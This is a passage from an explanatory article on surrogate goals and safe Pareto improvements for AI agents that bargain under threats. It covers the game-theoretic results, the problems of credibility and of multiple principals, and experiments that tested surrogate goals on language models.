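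The argument assumes that delegates ignore options that are worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If they played the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each would claim the desert a quarter of the time. War would break out in 1 case out of 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The improvement also holds for any other way of playing. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an improvement exists under their assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

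The guarantee compares the new instructions only with the default, so a country might do even better by, for example, ordering its delegate to claim the desert no matter what. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda discusses this as a gap in the justification for surrogate goals.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to close this gap. In their setting, players submit computer programs that can read each other's code, and each player chooses the program that seems best given what they expect from the others. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their usual strategies. If the result would be wasteful, it checks whether the other program proposes the same improvement, and if so carries out its part. Otherwise it follows its usual strategy.

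They show that players always expect to do at least as well with some program of this kind, provided they are sure that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each player is also willing to renegotiate at least as far as the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. For example, suppose two people want to meet and have three possible slots. The first is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to both. If each insists on their own favourite, they don't meet and both get 0. With renegotiation, each gets at least 1, however stubborn they were.

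If Carol can only ask for 20, the worst efficient outcome for the principals is to pay it. The result would then limit their loss to 20, even if talks fail and they would otherwise lose 80. It would help much less if she could demand everything they own. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their guarantee can't be raised in general. The guarantee requires programs that can read each other exactly and opponents who agree to take part. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks at less demanding arrangements, such as promises not to take certain actions, where other players can detect a breach by watching the game.

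### What Carol must believe

A surrogate goal works only if Carol believes the system has it. If she suspects a trick, she will threaten the workshop as before, and the principals are no worse off than without the surrogate. Baumann notes that an agent with such a goal has a reason to hide it, because people who learn about the goal may threaten it. It is easier to announce the change before making it. The agent may also want to protect the sphere with another surrogate, so it needs a commitment to stop after the first.

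Carol must also find the new threat about as useful as the old one. She won't switch to a less useful threat, and may punish the system for trying to weaken her, while a more useful one will lead her to make more threats. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that this is hard to achieve when only the threatener knows how much she would lose by carrying out the threat.

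In the running example, suppose wrecking the workshop would cost Carol either 100 or 200, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her average profit from a threat is 18 minus a tenth of this cost, which is 8 if the cost is 100 and -2 if it is 200. Without a surrogate, she therefore makes a threat only if the cost is 100.

| What making the sphere costs Carol | If the workshop would cost her 100 | If the workshop would cost her 200 | Principals' average loss |
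|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | threatens workshop | no threat | 13 |
| 150 | threatens workshop | threatens sphere | 22 |
| 90 | threatens sphere | threatens sphere | 18 |
| Just under the workshop's cost | threatens sphere | no threat | 9 |

A sphere that costs Carol 150 is the worst choice, because it fails to deflect the threat she would have made anyway and attracts a second one. A sphere that costs her 90 removes the harm completely, but the principals pay twice as often, so on balance it helps them only if the workshop is worth more than 180. The best surrogate is one whose cost to Carol rises and falls with the cost of the real harm, as Baumann recommends. Burning money comes closer to this than the platinum sphere does, because Carol can burn exactly what the attack would have cost her, provided that someone can find out that amount.

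Making failure harmless also creates a moral hazard, since people may then refuse more often or demand more. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects opponents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if accepting doesn't lead to higher demands against them, but it hasn't settled how to state this condition precisely. Adopting the surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain may meet the condition, because whoever sets the demands would already care about the sphere.

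### Whose fears, and whose money

A system that acts for several principals has to decide whose fears to replace with surrogates. If only Alice's workshop has a surrogate, Carol can threaten Bob's barn. A surrogate for one person may also be insufficient when a harm affects several people. Suppose that Alice's death has a utility of −80 for Alice and −50 for her mother Ruth. Carol could demand up to 130 by threatening Alice's life, but only up to 80 by threatening a surrogate that copies Alice's fear alone, so she has a reason to threaten Alice's life instead.

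Baumann worried about this for separate agents, who might all choose different surrogates or all choose the same one. He suggested a mapping in which surrogates overlap exactly as much as the original goals do, but saw no easy way for the agents to coordinate on it. A joint decision-maker has an advantage because it already has both utility functions, so it can see that the loss is 130 and give the surrogate the same weight.

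The payments are harder to settle, because a plain sum of utilities doesn't determine who should provide the money. In the running example they average 18. If Alice and Bob share them equally, Bob loses 9 because of a threat that has nothing to do with him. If Alice pays alone, she loses 18 even though she never gave in to threats before she joined. One argument for sharing is that if Bob has secretly hired Carol for half of her takings, he makes 9 when Alice pays alone, but nothing when he has to provide half of the money himself.

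A surrogate may also fail to be a Pareto improvement among the principals. If Bob would enjoy seeing the workshop burn, replacing it with a sphere makes him worse off, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would let him block the change.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person whom a language model advises or represents. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

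Researchers compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The third split the task into three separate requests: decide whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The final request doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless, so the model can't treat it more lightly. The fourth used the same three requests but added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

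After fine-tuning or with the three-step method, the models responded to surrogate threats much as they did to ordinary ones. The plain prompt did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and the plain prompt changed it by more than 10 when the models couldn't reason step by step. The researchers favour the three-step method overall.

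In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust the prompts until the responses varied. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were several generations old when the paper appeared.

More importantly, the experiment tested only the victim's side. The threats were fixed texts, so the results don't show whether a real Carol would believe in the surrogate or switch to it. Each scenario had a single victim with two possible responses. Oesterheld and colleagues don't know which surrogate would be right if a threat against one party also involved a third party, or if the victim could fight back, for instance by answering a smear campaign with its own advertisements.

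The Center on Long-Term Risk is now working on a different kind of test. Its research agenda includes looking for cases in which models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for finding such cases. A developer could also rule out these improvements by accident, with an instruction that seems prudent, such as never to change the system's values without human approval. The system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anybody. One reader of the agenda asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. The Center accepts that they probably would, but argues that they or their developers might first make commitments that they can't undo. It also reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly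 reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.
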